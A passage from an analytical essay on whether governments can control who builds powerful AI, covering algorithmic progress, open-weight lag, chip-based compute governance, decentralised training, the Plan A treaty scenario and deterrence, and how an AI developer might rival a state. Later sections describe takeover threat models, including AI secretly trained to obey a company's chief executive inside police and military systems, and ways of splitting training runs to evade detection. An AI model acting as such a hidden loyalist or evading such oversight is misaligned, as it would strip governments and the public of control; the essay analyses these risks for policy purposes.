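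But some of what counts as algorithmic progress can't be passed on from memory. Epoch AI notes that a gain of 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, although their designs are fairly similar. It attributes much of the gain to better training data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. An engineer can explain a new design to a friend over dinner, as the LessWrong commenter feared, but can't reproduce from memory a dataset that took a thousand specialists to write.

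A competitor can get some of that data by asking the finished model questions, then train a smaller model on the answers. This is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation probably helps explain how DeepSeek got close to OpenAI's o1 within months. It's mostly a way of catching up, since someone has to train the stronger model first. That model's owner can also make distillation harder by refusing to serve a competitor.

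### How far open-weight models lag

Open weights let people skip training altogether. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability, up from three months in its earlier measurement.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, compares the hacking abilities of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The institute also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months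 older.

The institute estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The network had no defenders, and the comparison doesn't show whether open models will soon match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. Later, in October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. The tests differ, so this doesn't prove that the gap has widened again.

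The real lag may be longer than the headline figures. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month lag would then be nearly eight months, which is still little time for a legislature to act.

These figures measure how soon everyone can download a capability, not how soon everyone could build it. Z.ai and DeepSeek, which made GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, are substantial companies with access to many chips, and they chose to publish their models. If such companies stopped publishing, an outsider with a thousandth of a leading lab's compute would have to wait for the compute needed for training to fall a thousandfold, which takes two or three years at 10× to 20× a year. The short lag is therefore evidence about a few companies' publishing decisions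 at least as much as about algorithms.

### What the $450 for Sky-T1 paid for

The LessWrong thread also cites Sky-T1, a model from the NovaSky team at the University of California, Berkeley. *Sky-T1* (2025) is subtitled "Train your own O1 preview model within $450". If an individual could train a rival to OpenAI's o1-preview from scratch for that price, it would strongly support the spread premise.

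The NovaSky team started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Alibaba had already trained. They collected worked solutions from QwQ, another Alibaba model, tidied them up with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and fine-tuned the Qwen model on the result. *Sky-T1-32B-Preview* gives the fine-tuning time as 19 hours on eight H100 chips, or 152 chip-hours. If those chip-hours cost $450, the rate was about $3 per hour, so the sum looks like the rent for the final training run.

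The $450 figure leaves out the researchers' salaries, any failed attempts, and above all the training of the three models they relied on. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text would take about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. Eight H100s running at peak speed for 19 hours could do at most about 5.5 × 10^20. The $450 run therefore used less than a six-thousandth of the computation needed to train such a model, which would have cost about $3 million or more at the same rental rate.

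Sky-T1's results against o1-preview were also mixed. It scored 43.3% on a 2024 mathematics competition and o1-preview scored 40.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. On a set of graduate-level science questions, o1-preview scored much higher, 75.2% to 56.8%.

The fine-tuning did raise the Qwen model's score in the mathematics competition from 16.7% to 43.3%. Sky-T1 shows that adding a new skill can cost less than a cheap laptop once capable weights and a good teacher model are available. That is good evidence for the commenter's worry about modifying models that are already public, but it gives almost no reason to think people can do without the large training run.

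### If AI systems do the research

The first LessWrong commenter expected the big labs' lead to erode once algorithmic innovation accelerated. AI systems that do AI research could cause this. If these systems raised g from 10 to 100, a thousandfold fall would take 1.5 years instead of three.

Whether the acceleration would feed on itself depends on the returns to research, which economists write as r. Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, each improvement yields enough extra AI research to produce the next one faster. If r is below 1, the acceleration fades. An Epoch AI analysis reports estimates on both sides of 1. It argues that they are too low because they assume software improves only 3× a year, but also too high because they credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. The analysis leans against an explosion,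 but gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement in a year if AI research is automated.

Past data can't settle this. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capabilities began to improve almost twice as fast around April 2024. But their method detects an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that don't contain one, and the speed-up fell just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. AI systems were doing very little independent research in early 2024, so the speed-up isn't evidence that automated research has started to compound. Epoch AI's higher estimate for 2026 isn't evidence of that either, since it is higher partly because it counts later training stages that the older figure left out.

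Faster research also doesn't necessarily spread powerful AI faster. A lab with more chips can run more automated researchers and keep their discoveries secret. The cost of a capability then falls quickly inside the lab, while outsiders have only the methods that leak or that they discover themselves. For a while at least, automated research could widen the lead that the commenter expected it to erode, and the danger would then be one company with too much power.

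### How much of the spread premise holds

The claim that AI power depends mainly on algorithms is weak. Better algorithms make each chip more useful, so developers with more chips gain more from the same idea. The best methods may also give large developers a bigger advantage than their extra chips alone would.

The claim that nobody can stop the spread is more plausible, provided it's about a fixed level of capability. Secrecy can delay the spread of a method, but employees leave, competitors copy, and training a model to that level gets cheaper every year. If a model at that level can do terrible harm, it doesn't help much that someone else has a better one.

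Step 4 of the argument set out at the start is that governments can't choose who will hold powerful AI. The data support this for capabilities that are a few years old, and for newer ones if somebody publishes the weights, but not for capabilities at the frontier. For now, those reach everyone else fastest through a small number of companies that own or rent a great many chips, and governments know who these companies are.

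## Controlling who can build through chips and agreements

The most developed reply to the spread premise is that a government might control the hardware people need to use an algorithm, even if nobody can keep the algorithm from spreading.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the first full case for controlling AI development through chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that a large collection of AI chips is detectable, because it fills a building and can draw as much power as a town. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse a customer. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count the chips and calculate how many operations they can perform in a month. Algorithms have none of these properties. But Sastry and colleagues conceded that better algorithms and hardware would weaken this control over time.

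### From the chip factory to the off switch

Very few companies can make the chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan uses those machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, many of which Nvidia designs in California. Two South Korean companies and an American company make nearly all the fast memory that goes with them. The governments of these countries can tell the companies whom to supply.

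To control who trains powerful models, a government would first require chip sellers to report their customers, which would give it a list of everyone who owns chips in large numbers. It would then pass a law requiring developers to report, or get a licence for, any training run that uses more than a set number of operations.

Somebody also has to check that the chips stay where the buyer said they would be. Inspectors can visit, or a server can check a chip's location remotely. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, though anyone who extracts the key can fake the reply from elsewhere. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the UN's scientific advisers, discusses both controlling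 where the hardware goes and building such functions into it.

Inspectors can't tell from a chip's location what its owner is doing with it. They therefore have to confirm that known data centres are used only for the work their owners declared, and that nobody is running a hidden one.

If a developer breaks the rules, the government can stop it from buying more chips or cut the power to the ones it has. Blocking chip sales takes very little force, because even an army that could protect a data centre from the police couldn't make TSMC deliver next year's chips.

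### Thresholds and export controls in 2026

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is the best available measure for deciding which general-purpose models regulators should scrutinize, because it correlates with capability and risk. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties at 10^25. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the European threshold remains, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 uses 10^26.

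The European and Californian laws require developers to assess and disclose risks, but not to ask permission before training, so neither law controls who may build powerful AI.

Export controls come closer to limiting who can build powerful AI. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making them, though it has loosened and tightened the rules several times. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began judging licence applications for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the best, case by case instead of refusing them by default. Smugglers also evade the controls. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad that they aren't allowed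 to buy.

Many of the tools for finding such chips still have to be built. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) list chip tracking among the policies that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was still asking for in July 2026. Export controls can also slow only foreign developers, so they do nothing about an American company that grows too powerful.

### Training over the internet

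Large training runs are easiest to track when they happen in one place, and until recently they more or less had to. In a common method called data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and train it on different text. After every step, they exchange and average their changes to keep the copies identical. For a model with 72 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one exchange means sending 144 gigabytes. That would take nearly 40 minutes over a 500-megabit internet connection, while the training step may take seconds, so the chips would sit idle almost all the time.

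Newer methods let each group of chips train alone for many steps before it shares the total change. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), this often cuts communication as much as 500-fold. The groups can also send only the biggest changes, rounded to a couple of bits, and carry the rest over to the next exchange. This compressed the exchanges about 146-fold in the training of Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model finished in early 2026. The chips computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds communicating over ordinary internet connections, so they were computing about 94.5% of the time.

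Kryś and colleagues distinguish two uses of these methods. In *distributed* training, one company coordinates several of its own sites. In *decentralised* training, many owners contribute machines and nobody is in charge.

Big companies have a good reason to spread training across several sites, because few places can supply enough electricity for a giant data centre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* cites the head of the largest American utility, who said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five gigawatts would take some work. A company that wants ten gigawatts could build ten sites and train one model across them. OpenAI and Google have already trained models across several data centres. Inspectors then have more sites to visit, but the government still knows which company is doing the training.

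Decentralised training would be a much bigger problem for compute governance, but the models it has produced so far are weak. The start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion parameters, in 2025. The company took Alibaba's QwQ-32B and added reinforcement learning on machines around the world, rather than training a model from scratch. Reinforcement learning suits such machines because each can generate its own attempts at a problem and send back only the results. Kryś and colleagues mention tests in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than QwQ-32B, though they can't tell whether decentralisation is the cause.

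Covenant-72B is a better test because its contributors did train it from scratch, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb as for Sky-T1, that took

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations,

which is about a twentieth of the European threshold. Outside estimates for Grok 4, a frontier model that xAI released in 2025, are around 5 × 10^26, or about a thousand times as much. Covenant-72B's developers reported test scores roughly level with those of Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023.

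The gap doesn't seem to be closing quickly. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in late 2024 with about 6 × 10^22 operations. Covenant-72B used eight times as many about 16 months later. That is growth of nearly 5× a year, about the same as for the largest frontier runs. But two models are very weak evidence of a trend, and one rich sponsor could change the growth rate.

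At its peak, Folding@home, a project in which volunteers donate computing time to simulate proteins, had 280,000 graphics processors and passed 10^18 operations per second. Training a model at that speed for a whole year, with no waste, would amount to about 3 × 10^25 operations, a sixteenth of the estimate for Grok 4. Kryś and colleagues warn against converting Folding@home's speed directly into training compute, because training an AI model is a very different kind of work. The true number would probably be a lot lower.

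They worry more about developers who hide what they are doing. A developer could split a large training run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small, legal job, much as money launderers split up their deposits. The cloud companies might notice regular bursts of data between the sites if they compared records. But INTELLECT-1's machines exchanged data only every 38 minutes, and a developer could space the exchanges further apart to disguise the pattern.

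If a training network had no coordinator, a government would also have nobody to order to stop. Kryś and colleagues found no fully decentralised training system in 2025, but several start-ups wanted to build one. The position paper *Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* argues that such networks would reduce the risks from frontier models, and Kryś and colleagues list less concentrated power as a possible benefit.

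Kryś and colleagues still expect the richest companies to stay ahead, since those companies can also use the new methods. Low-communication training changes where the chips can be, but a training run still needs just as many. Kryś and colleagues therefore think export controls will stay relevant, and suggest extending them to memory speed and to the equipment that connects chips within a server.

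### Ball's case against thresholds

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on technology policy in the White House, doubts thresholds for a simpler reason. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he points out that compute costs money, so developers try to use less of it even when no law gives them a reason to. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to reach this year will take 10^25 next year. A fixed threshold will stop catching models with that capability, but if lawmakers keep lowering it, they will eventually be regulating universities.

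Ball's later Hyperdimensional post, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, grants that Biden's compute threshold was good enough for getting OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to talk to the government, but objects to using one for rules that impose real costs. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes writing laws for large AI developers instead of for particular models or uses.

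A commenter on Hyperdimensional agreed with Ball about decentralised training and thought it threatened nearly all forms of AI governance "that have any teeth", but still considered chips the best point of enforcement. The commenter argued that if a company refuses to test its models, shutting off its data centre is much nicer than jailing its employees. If a country breaks an AI arms agreement, other countries can hardly control its ideas or its military researchers, whereas chips have no rights to respect.

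Ball and the commenter can both be right, because Ball is mostly discussing how a regulator should choose which developers to watch, while the commenter is discussing what to do when a developer refuses to obey. A law could cover companies because they are large and still cut off chips to any that break it. But Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach doesn't help with small developers, and the commenter's won't either once a dangerous model can be built with only a few chips.

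### Plan A

A national law can't stop foreign developers, so the more ambitious proposals involve agreements between states. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises a scenario that Kokotajlo's group published that July. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, starting about a year before AI systems would otherwise take over AI research.

The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is fairly easy because so few factories make them. They then trace existing chips through sales records and move them into licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. All AI research becomes public, and both countries raise a ceiling on capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they pause when AI is about as good as the best human experts and use it to work on alignment. Each government continues to regulate its own companies.

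The group expects the two countries to find about 98.5% of the chips. A reader commenting on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes its estimate that a secret Chinese project could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States obtaining clear evidence. The median is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before accounting for the chance of detection.

At 40% of their peak speed, these chips could perform about 5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, ten times the estimate for Grok 4. A hidden project of this size could build something more powerful than any model from 2025, but the group argues that it would do so slowly. It estimates that ten times as much compute makes automated AI research about five times as fast. By that rule, a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would work about 19 times more slowly than one with all of them, so a surge that would take the whole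 world a year would take the project almost two decades. This is roughly consistent with the group's estimate that the hidden project would take over ten years to become decisive.

Plan A gives the legal projects a big lead over a hidden project as long as the deal holds, but it doesn't prevent the hidden project from reaching some fixed level of danger, such as the ability to design a pathogen.

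Reaching the deal may be harder than verifying it. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands each control part of the supply chain, and that each would bargain for something in return. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, says the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, the American president and Xi Jinping shout at and threaten each other over a new training method. Kokotajlo replied that even such a loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and invited the critic to design something better.

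He and his co-authors don't expect governments to adopt Plan A. They give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

### Deterrence, and what a full stop would take

Deterrence might restrain states that can't reach an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps starting with a cyberattack and bombing the data centres if that fails. Each state holds back because it expects its rivals to sabotage any such attempt.

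MAIM works only if rivals can detect a project and the project has something large enough to attack. Like compute governance, it therefore depends on chips being concentrated. It would do little to deter a group that trains its model on a few dozen chips in an office.

Plan A includes a more formal arrangement, mutually assured compute destruction, which *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes as a version of MAIM. The United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them without attacking American soil, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep running.

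But it may be hard to know when to use this power. As the critic of Plan A's dispute procedure points out, no signal would reveal a dangerous surge in AI as clearly as radar reveals missiles in the air to both sides, and experts would probably disagree about whether one had started. A government might also destroy its rival's chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for example because its own economy depends less on chips.

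Other people want to stop progress towards superintelligence altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs, track chips and verify how their owners use them. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, but people could keep using current AI.

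The research ban is the hardest part to enforce, but it is difficult to do without. If researchers keep finding better methods, a fixed cap on computing operations will allow more capable models every year. A government can't track ideas the way it tracks chips, so it would have to monitor researchers, which would require a much more intrusive state.

Kokotajlo's group doesn't recommend a complete shutdown, which it calls Plan S, because getting countries to join and keeping them in would be hard. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people and AI systems working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. But he thinks the plan has some chance of producing evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a complete shutdown.

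### Forethought's "dry tinder" objection

Plan A slows progress in algorithms but lets countries keep building data centres. In July 2026, Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, in which its researcher Tom Davidson argues that this could make the eventual danger worse. He compares the extra chips to dry wood piled up inside a city while a fire burns at the gates.

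He applies the group's own estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, a period of runaway progress in which AI systems improve AI, about five times faster. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would go 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than without the deal. If the deal broke down in 2040, the explosion would go 5^4 = 625 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

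More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start such an explosion. They would know which algorithms to use because Plan A makes companies publish their research, including methods that regulators then ban. This may be the more important half of the objection for the question of who can build powerful AI. Plan A deliberately lets others catch up so that no single company or country gets a monopoly. If enforcement then failed, governments would face many more builders than when the deal began.

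Mutually assured compute destruction is supposed to prevent cheating, but Davidson doubts that anyone would carry it out. The fear of retaliation that stops countries from firing nuclear weapons would also stop China from destroying a cheating America's data centres, because China would then lose its own. China would also be in a worse position in a later race, since both countries keep some chips in storage and the United States has far more of them. Davidson calculates that China's compute would fall from half of America's to a tenth. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could be programmed to bomb the data centres without a human decision.

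He would prefer instead to ban new data centres and chip factories, and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. He admits that this has a big drawback, because a very large model that reasons in readable text is probably safer than a smaller, cleverer one whose reasoning nobody can read. But a country can add chips later if software turns out to be the more dangerous route, whereas it will be very reluctant to destroy chips it has already built.

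The AI Futures Project had already recognised that a race after a failed deal might start with far more compute. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez it could be ten or a hundred times more, which is why the plan lets countries destroy whatever compute they have added. In the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, the group defended limiting algorithms instead of chips because algorithms, unlike compute, spread to secret projects. The post itself concedes that a version limiting compute would be "more enforceable".

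A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on LessWrong challenged the arithmetic, pointing out that some steps in research take time no matter how many chips one has. If an experiment takes a week, a researcher with 10,000 times more compute can run more experiments at once but still has to wait a week for the results. This is a strong reason to doubt that anyone could fit a year's progress into a day. It is less of a problem for the estimate of 25 times, and it doesn't affect the number of projects.

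On Forethought's site, another reader thought good verification would solve most of Davidson's problems. Verification would help detect cheating, but a government that knows about a violation may still refuse to wreck its own economy. The same reader objected more convincingly that the software route is much less predictable. A new method that learns from far less data could arrive at any time, and the two governments would have to agree on which research to allow.

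Limiting chips seems the better way to keep control over who can build powerful AI. It leaves fewer projects able to advance rapidly when the deal ends, and inspectors can check compliance more easily. Its main weakness is that secret projects would benefit from any leaked algorithms. Davidson would reduce this risk by improving security and favouring algorithms that work well only on very large numbers of chips, but nobody knows whether enough such algorithms exist.

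### How long control can last

Control over building ends when people can gather enough chips for a dangerous model without anyone noticing. Let R be the compute that such a model needs today, divided by the compute that people can gather unnoticed. Let g again be the yearly gain from better algorithms, and let chips improve by 1.3× a year. If the hidden project's budget stays the same, the time until it can train the model is

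T = ln R / ln(1.3 × g).

Grok 4's estimated training compute is about a thousand times Covenant-72B's. R = 1,000 is therefore a reasonable guess for a model as dangerous as today's frontier models and a group that can secretly match Covenant-72B. If the dangerous model needs a hundred times Grok 4's compute, R is 100,000.

| Yearly gain g | Years if R = 1,000 | Years if R = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
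| 10× | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 3× | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| 1.5× | 10.3 | 17.2 |

Making R ten times larger, for instance by finding nine tenths of the hidden chips, adds less than a year if algorithms improve tenfold a year, and nearly three and a half years if they improve by 50% a year. Better inspection therefore helps, but the speed of algorithmic progress matters more, and governments have much less control over it. Limits on chips might slow this progress, because researchers need large computers to test many of their ideas.

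The formula assumes steady progress. A single invention that let someone match a frontier model with a modest computer would immediately end control through chips. In a reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commenter argues that discontinuous improvements that work with much less than frontier compute have been rare. That is somewhat reassuring for a five-year plan, but less so for a thirty-year plan.

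Governments could also regulate smaller machines, but for now they have little need to. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that an H100 costs about $40,000 and that hundreds of cheap chips make a poor substitute because of limited memory and delays between chips. But a commenter there points out that the plan considers restricting consumer hardware if people start buying much more of it. The rules would then affect everyone who wants a good home computer and would be much less popular.

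Astral Codex Ten expects agreements of this kind to become impossible within decades, once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI. The table suggests academic hardware could reach that point within ten years unless governments also slow research. In that case, chip control would only delay the world the LessWrong commenter describes, in which basically everyone can train a powerful AI.

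Even that delay depends on governments using their control, and so far they mostly ask large developers to file reports.

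## How an AI developer could become a state within a state

Even if governments can't choose who builds powerful AI, a developer becomes a state within a state only if it is strong enough to resist them. The LessWrong commenter expected developers to become that strong soon but didn't explain how. This needs explaining, because a very clever AI can't by itself stop a police officer from unplugging the computer it runs on.

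### What resisting a government takes

A state within a state can't depend on hiding from the police, because it couldn't tax or forbid anything without revealing where it is. Hezbollah kept its telephone network in 2008 even though Lebanon's cabinet knew about it. To be as secure as Hezbollah was, an AI developer would need an income, energy and chips, physical protection, some means of coercion, and people or machines that obey it even when the government orders them not to.

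AI could make it much easier for a group with few staff to earn an income, whether by writing software, trading or committing fraud. But legal income comes from customers and passes through banks, so a court can freeze it. Cryptocurrency is harder to freeze, but the group still has to buy electricity and equipment from companies that the government can punish for supplying it.

Energy and chips are harder to protect. A group can use better algorithms to get more out of its chips, and can hack into other people's machines for a while, but it has to get replacements for worn-out chips from a handful of factories. A thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly as much power as a thousand American homes, so a group could hide them in an ordinary industrial building. But a one-gigawatt data centre draws about 700 times as much, and the police can find it from a map of power lines.

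AI could help guard a building by watching cameras or warning of a raid, but it can't stop soldiers from entering unless it also controls weapons. The trained model is much easier to protect than the building. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 fits on a single hard drive, so its owner can hide copies in several countries. The model would then survive a raid, though the owner would need new chips to run it.

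As for coercion, AI will probably help with hacking first, because hacking needs no factory. A group that could shut down the power grid might deter the police from raiding it. But the threat gets weaker as the government repairs its software, and carrying it out often reveals the flaw that made it possible. Drones and biological weapons don't have this problem, but somebody has to buy the materials and make them. (A group can kill a great many people without being able to hold off an army for a day. That calls for defences of a different kind.)

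AI could most change how leaders secure obedience. Rulers and rebels have always needed people to fight for them, and some have fallen because their soldiers refused to shoot. Employees of an AI company can resign, talk to the police or go to prison. An AI system trained to obey the chief executive would do their work without these risks, and keeping officials loyal, a problem Weber described, would become a matter of how the AI is trained.

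AI can replace a lot of labour and skill, but the police can still seize a developer's chips, cut its power lines and freeze its bank accounts. Robots that could build weapons and power plants would remove some of the developer's dependence on things the state can take away, although the government might notice the factories while they were being built.

### Many small groups with the same AI

Suppose a powerful new algorithm leaks and everybody has it. If each copy of the AI needs one chip, an armed group with 1,000 chips can run 1,000 copies, while a government with access to a million chips can run a million.

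Both sides search the software of the national power grid for serious flaws, the group to exploit them and the government to repair them. If every copy works equally well and searches at random, the chance that the group finds a particular flaw first is

1,000 / (1,000 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.1%.

If the software has 10,000 such flaws, the government finds about 9,990 of them first and the group finds about ten. The government could also use its extra chips to train a better model. The earlier estimates of algorithmic progress imply that a thousand times as much compute improves a model about as much as two to six years of progress in methods.

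This is a serious problem for the rival premise, because the ability to resist a government depends on power relative to that government, and the government keeps its lead in chips after the leak.

The example leaves out several things that favour the group. Ten flaws might be enough to black out a city. The government also has to get the grid's operators to install its repairs, and until they do, the group can find the same flaws and use them.

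The government might not be able to use a million chips, either. Companies own most of the chips, so it would have to rent or commandeer them. If it used only one in a hundred for defence, perhaps because its agencies adopt AI as slowly as Hammond expects, its advantage would fall to ten to one. The group would then find about 900 of the 10,000 flaws first.

Finally, there may be more than one group. A thousand groups of this size would together have as many chips as the government. To match the government, they would have to work together, which armed groups often fail to do. But even groups that hate one another could overload the police.

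Small groups could therefore do a lot of damage, and together they could overwhelm a weak government. But it's hard to see how any one of them could openly defy a government that uses the same AI on far more hardware.

### One company with a long lead

The government loses this advantage if one company has both the best algorithms and a large share of the chips. Ajeya Cotra's *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) describes how that could happen.

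Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, begins with the state's growing dependence on AI. Police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, and she thinks they will need AI to protect people from AI. Software developers already use it to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them. Auditors may need it to detect fraud that moves too fast for humans to follow, and police may need it to stop assassinations by drone.

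As long as several companies sell equally good AI, a government can use one company's system to guard against another's. Cotra points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a vast gap in capability. If Anthropic held that lead, people might have to rely entirely on its AI, Claude, to protect them from Claude itself.

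She gives no figures for the gap, but the measure of algorithmic progress used earlier gives a rough idea. Suppose two companies have equal hardware, and one is three months ahead. If methods improve 10-fold a year, its lead is worth

10^(3/12) ≈ 1.8 times as much effective compute.

If AI researchers speed this up to 100,000-fold a year, the same three-month lead is worth 100,000^(3/12), or about 18 times. That equals 15 months of progress at today's pace, which is bad for the second company though not hopeless. But if the whole 100,000-fold improvement happens in the first three months, before the second company's own acceleration begins, the gap is 100,000-fold, or five years at today's pace. So Cotra's scenario requires extremely fast acceleration, and she says that it depends heavily on the speed.

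The leading company could then keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the American military. This is the harder route, because the company would have to build the weapons before competitors caught up or the government noticed.

The easier route is to sell the AI to the government. If the police and the army relied on an AI that the company had trained to obey the company's chief executive, the government would in effect be full of double agents. The company wouldn't need its own weapons, buildings or power lines, because its AI would already be running the state's.

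Even without secret loyalties, dependence would weaken enforcement. The police could still walk into the company's data centre and switch it off, but they would be switching off the country's defences along with it. (Cotra's remedies are to make companies sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law.)

### Whether the government would step in first

A company in this position might be able to overpower foreign governments as well as its own. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, might become a de facto world government. Whoever governs the project decides what its AI should obey. If AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, the project might then raise an army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and stop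 anyone else from building superintelligence. Forethought calls this speculative and published the note as unfinished work.

But Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to end up in this position. The company's home government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over once it becomes too powerful. Other countries could also threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, unless they get access to the model.

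A reader called Linch replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than her scenario. The president and his officials would then have a lot of control over when a company releases its models and what goals it trains them to pursue. Linch finds this worrying too, because it also concentrates power.

Nationalisation would preserve the state's monopoly on force, so it is a good objection to the premise that a developer could become a rival to the state. But the government would have to act before the decisive improvement is complete and before the army depends on the company. If that improvement takes three months and the company keeps its best model secret, officials may see only an older one. Even if soldiers seize the data centre, the AI might still obey the company's former head, and the government would then have to turn it off and do without it.

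Forethought expects that if a government intervenes, it will end up running a project "set up in haste". Forethought therefore prefers that a coalition of democratic governments lead the work from the start, under a temporary arrangement they would have to renegotiate later.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A 2026 dispute gave some evidence of what happens when an AI company refuses a government's demand. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, and it couldn't alter a model or shut it down once the military had it.

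In late 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law hadn't caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

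On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security.

Anthropic refused, and President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Department of War up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and in March he designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic told the courts it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions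 of dollars.

Anthropic sued in California and Washington. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it, and found no sign that officials really feared sabotage. The day after the government's formal decision, Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose memo justified it, had emailed Amodei about a new contract and said they were "very close".

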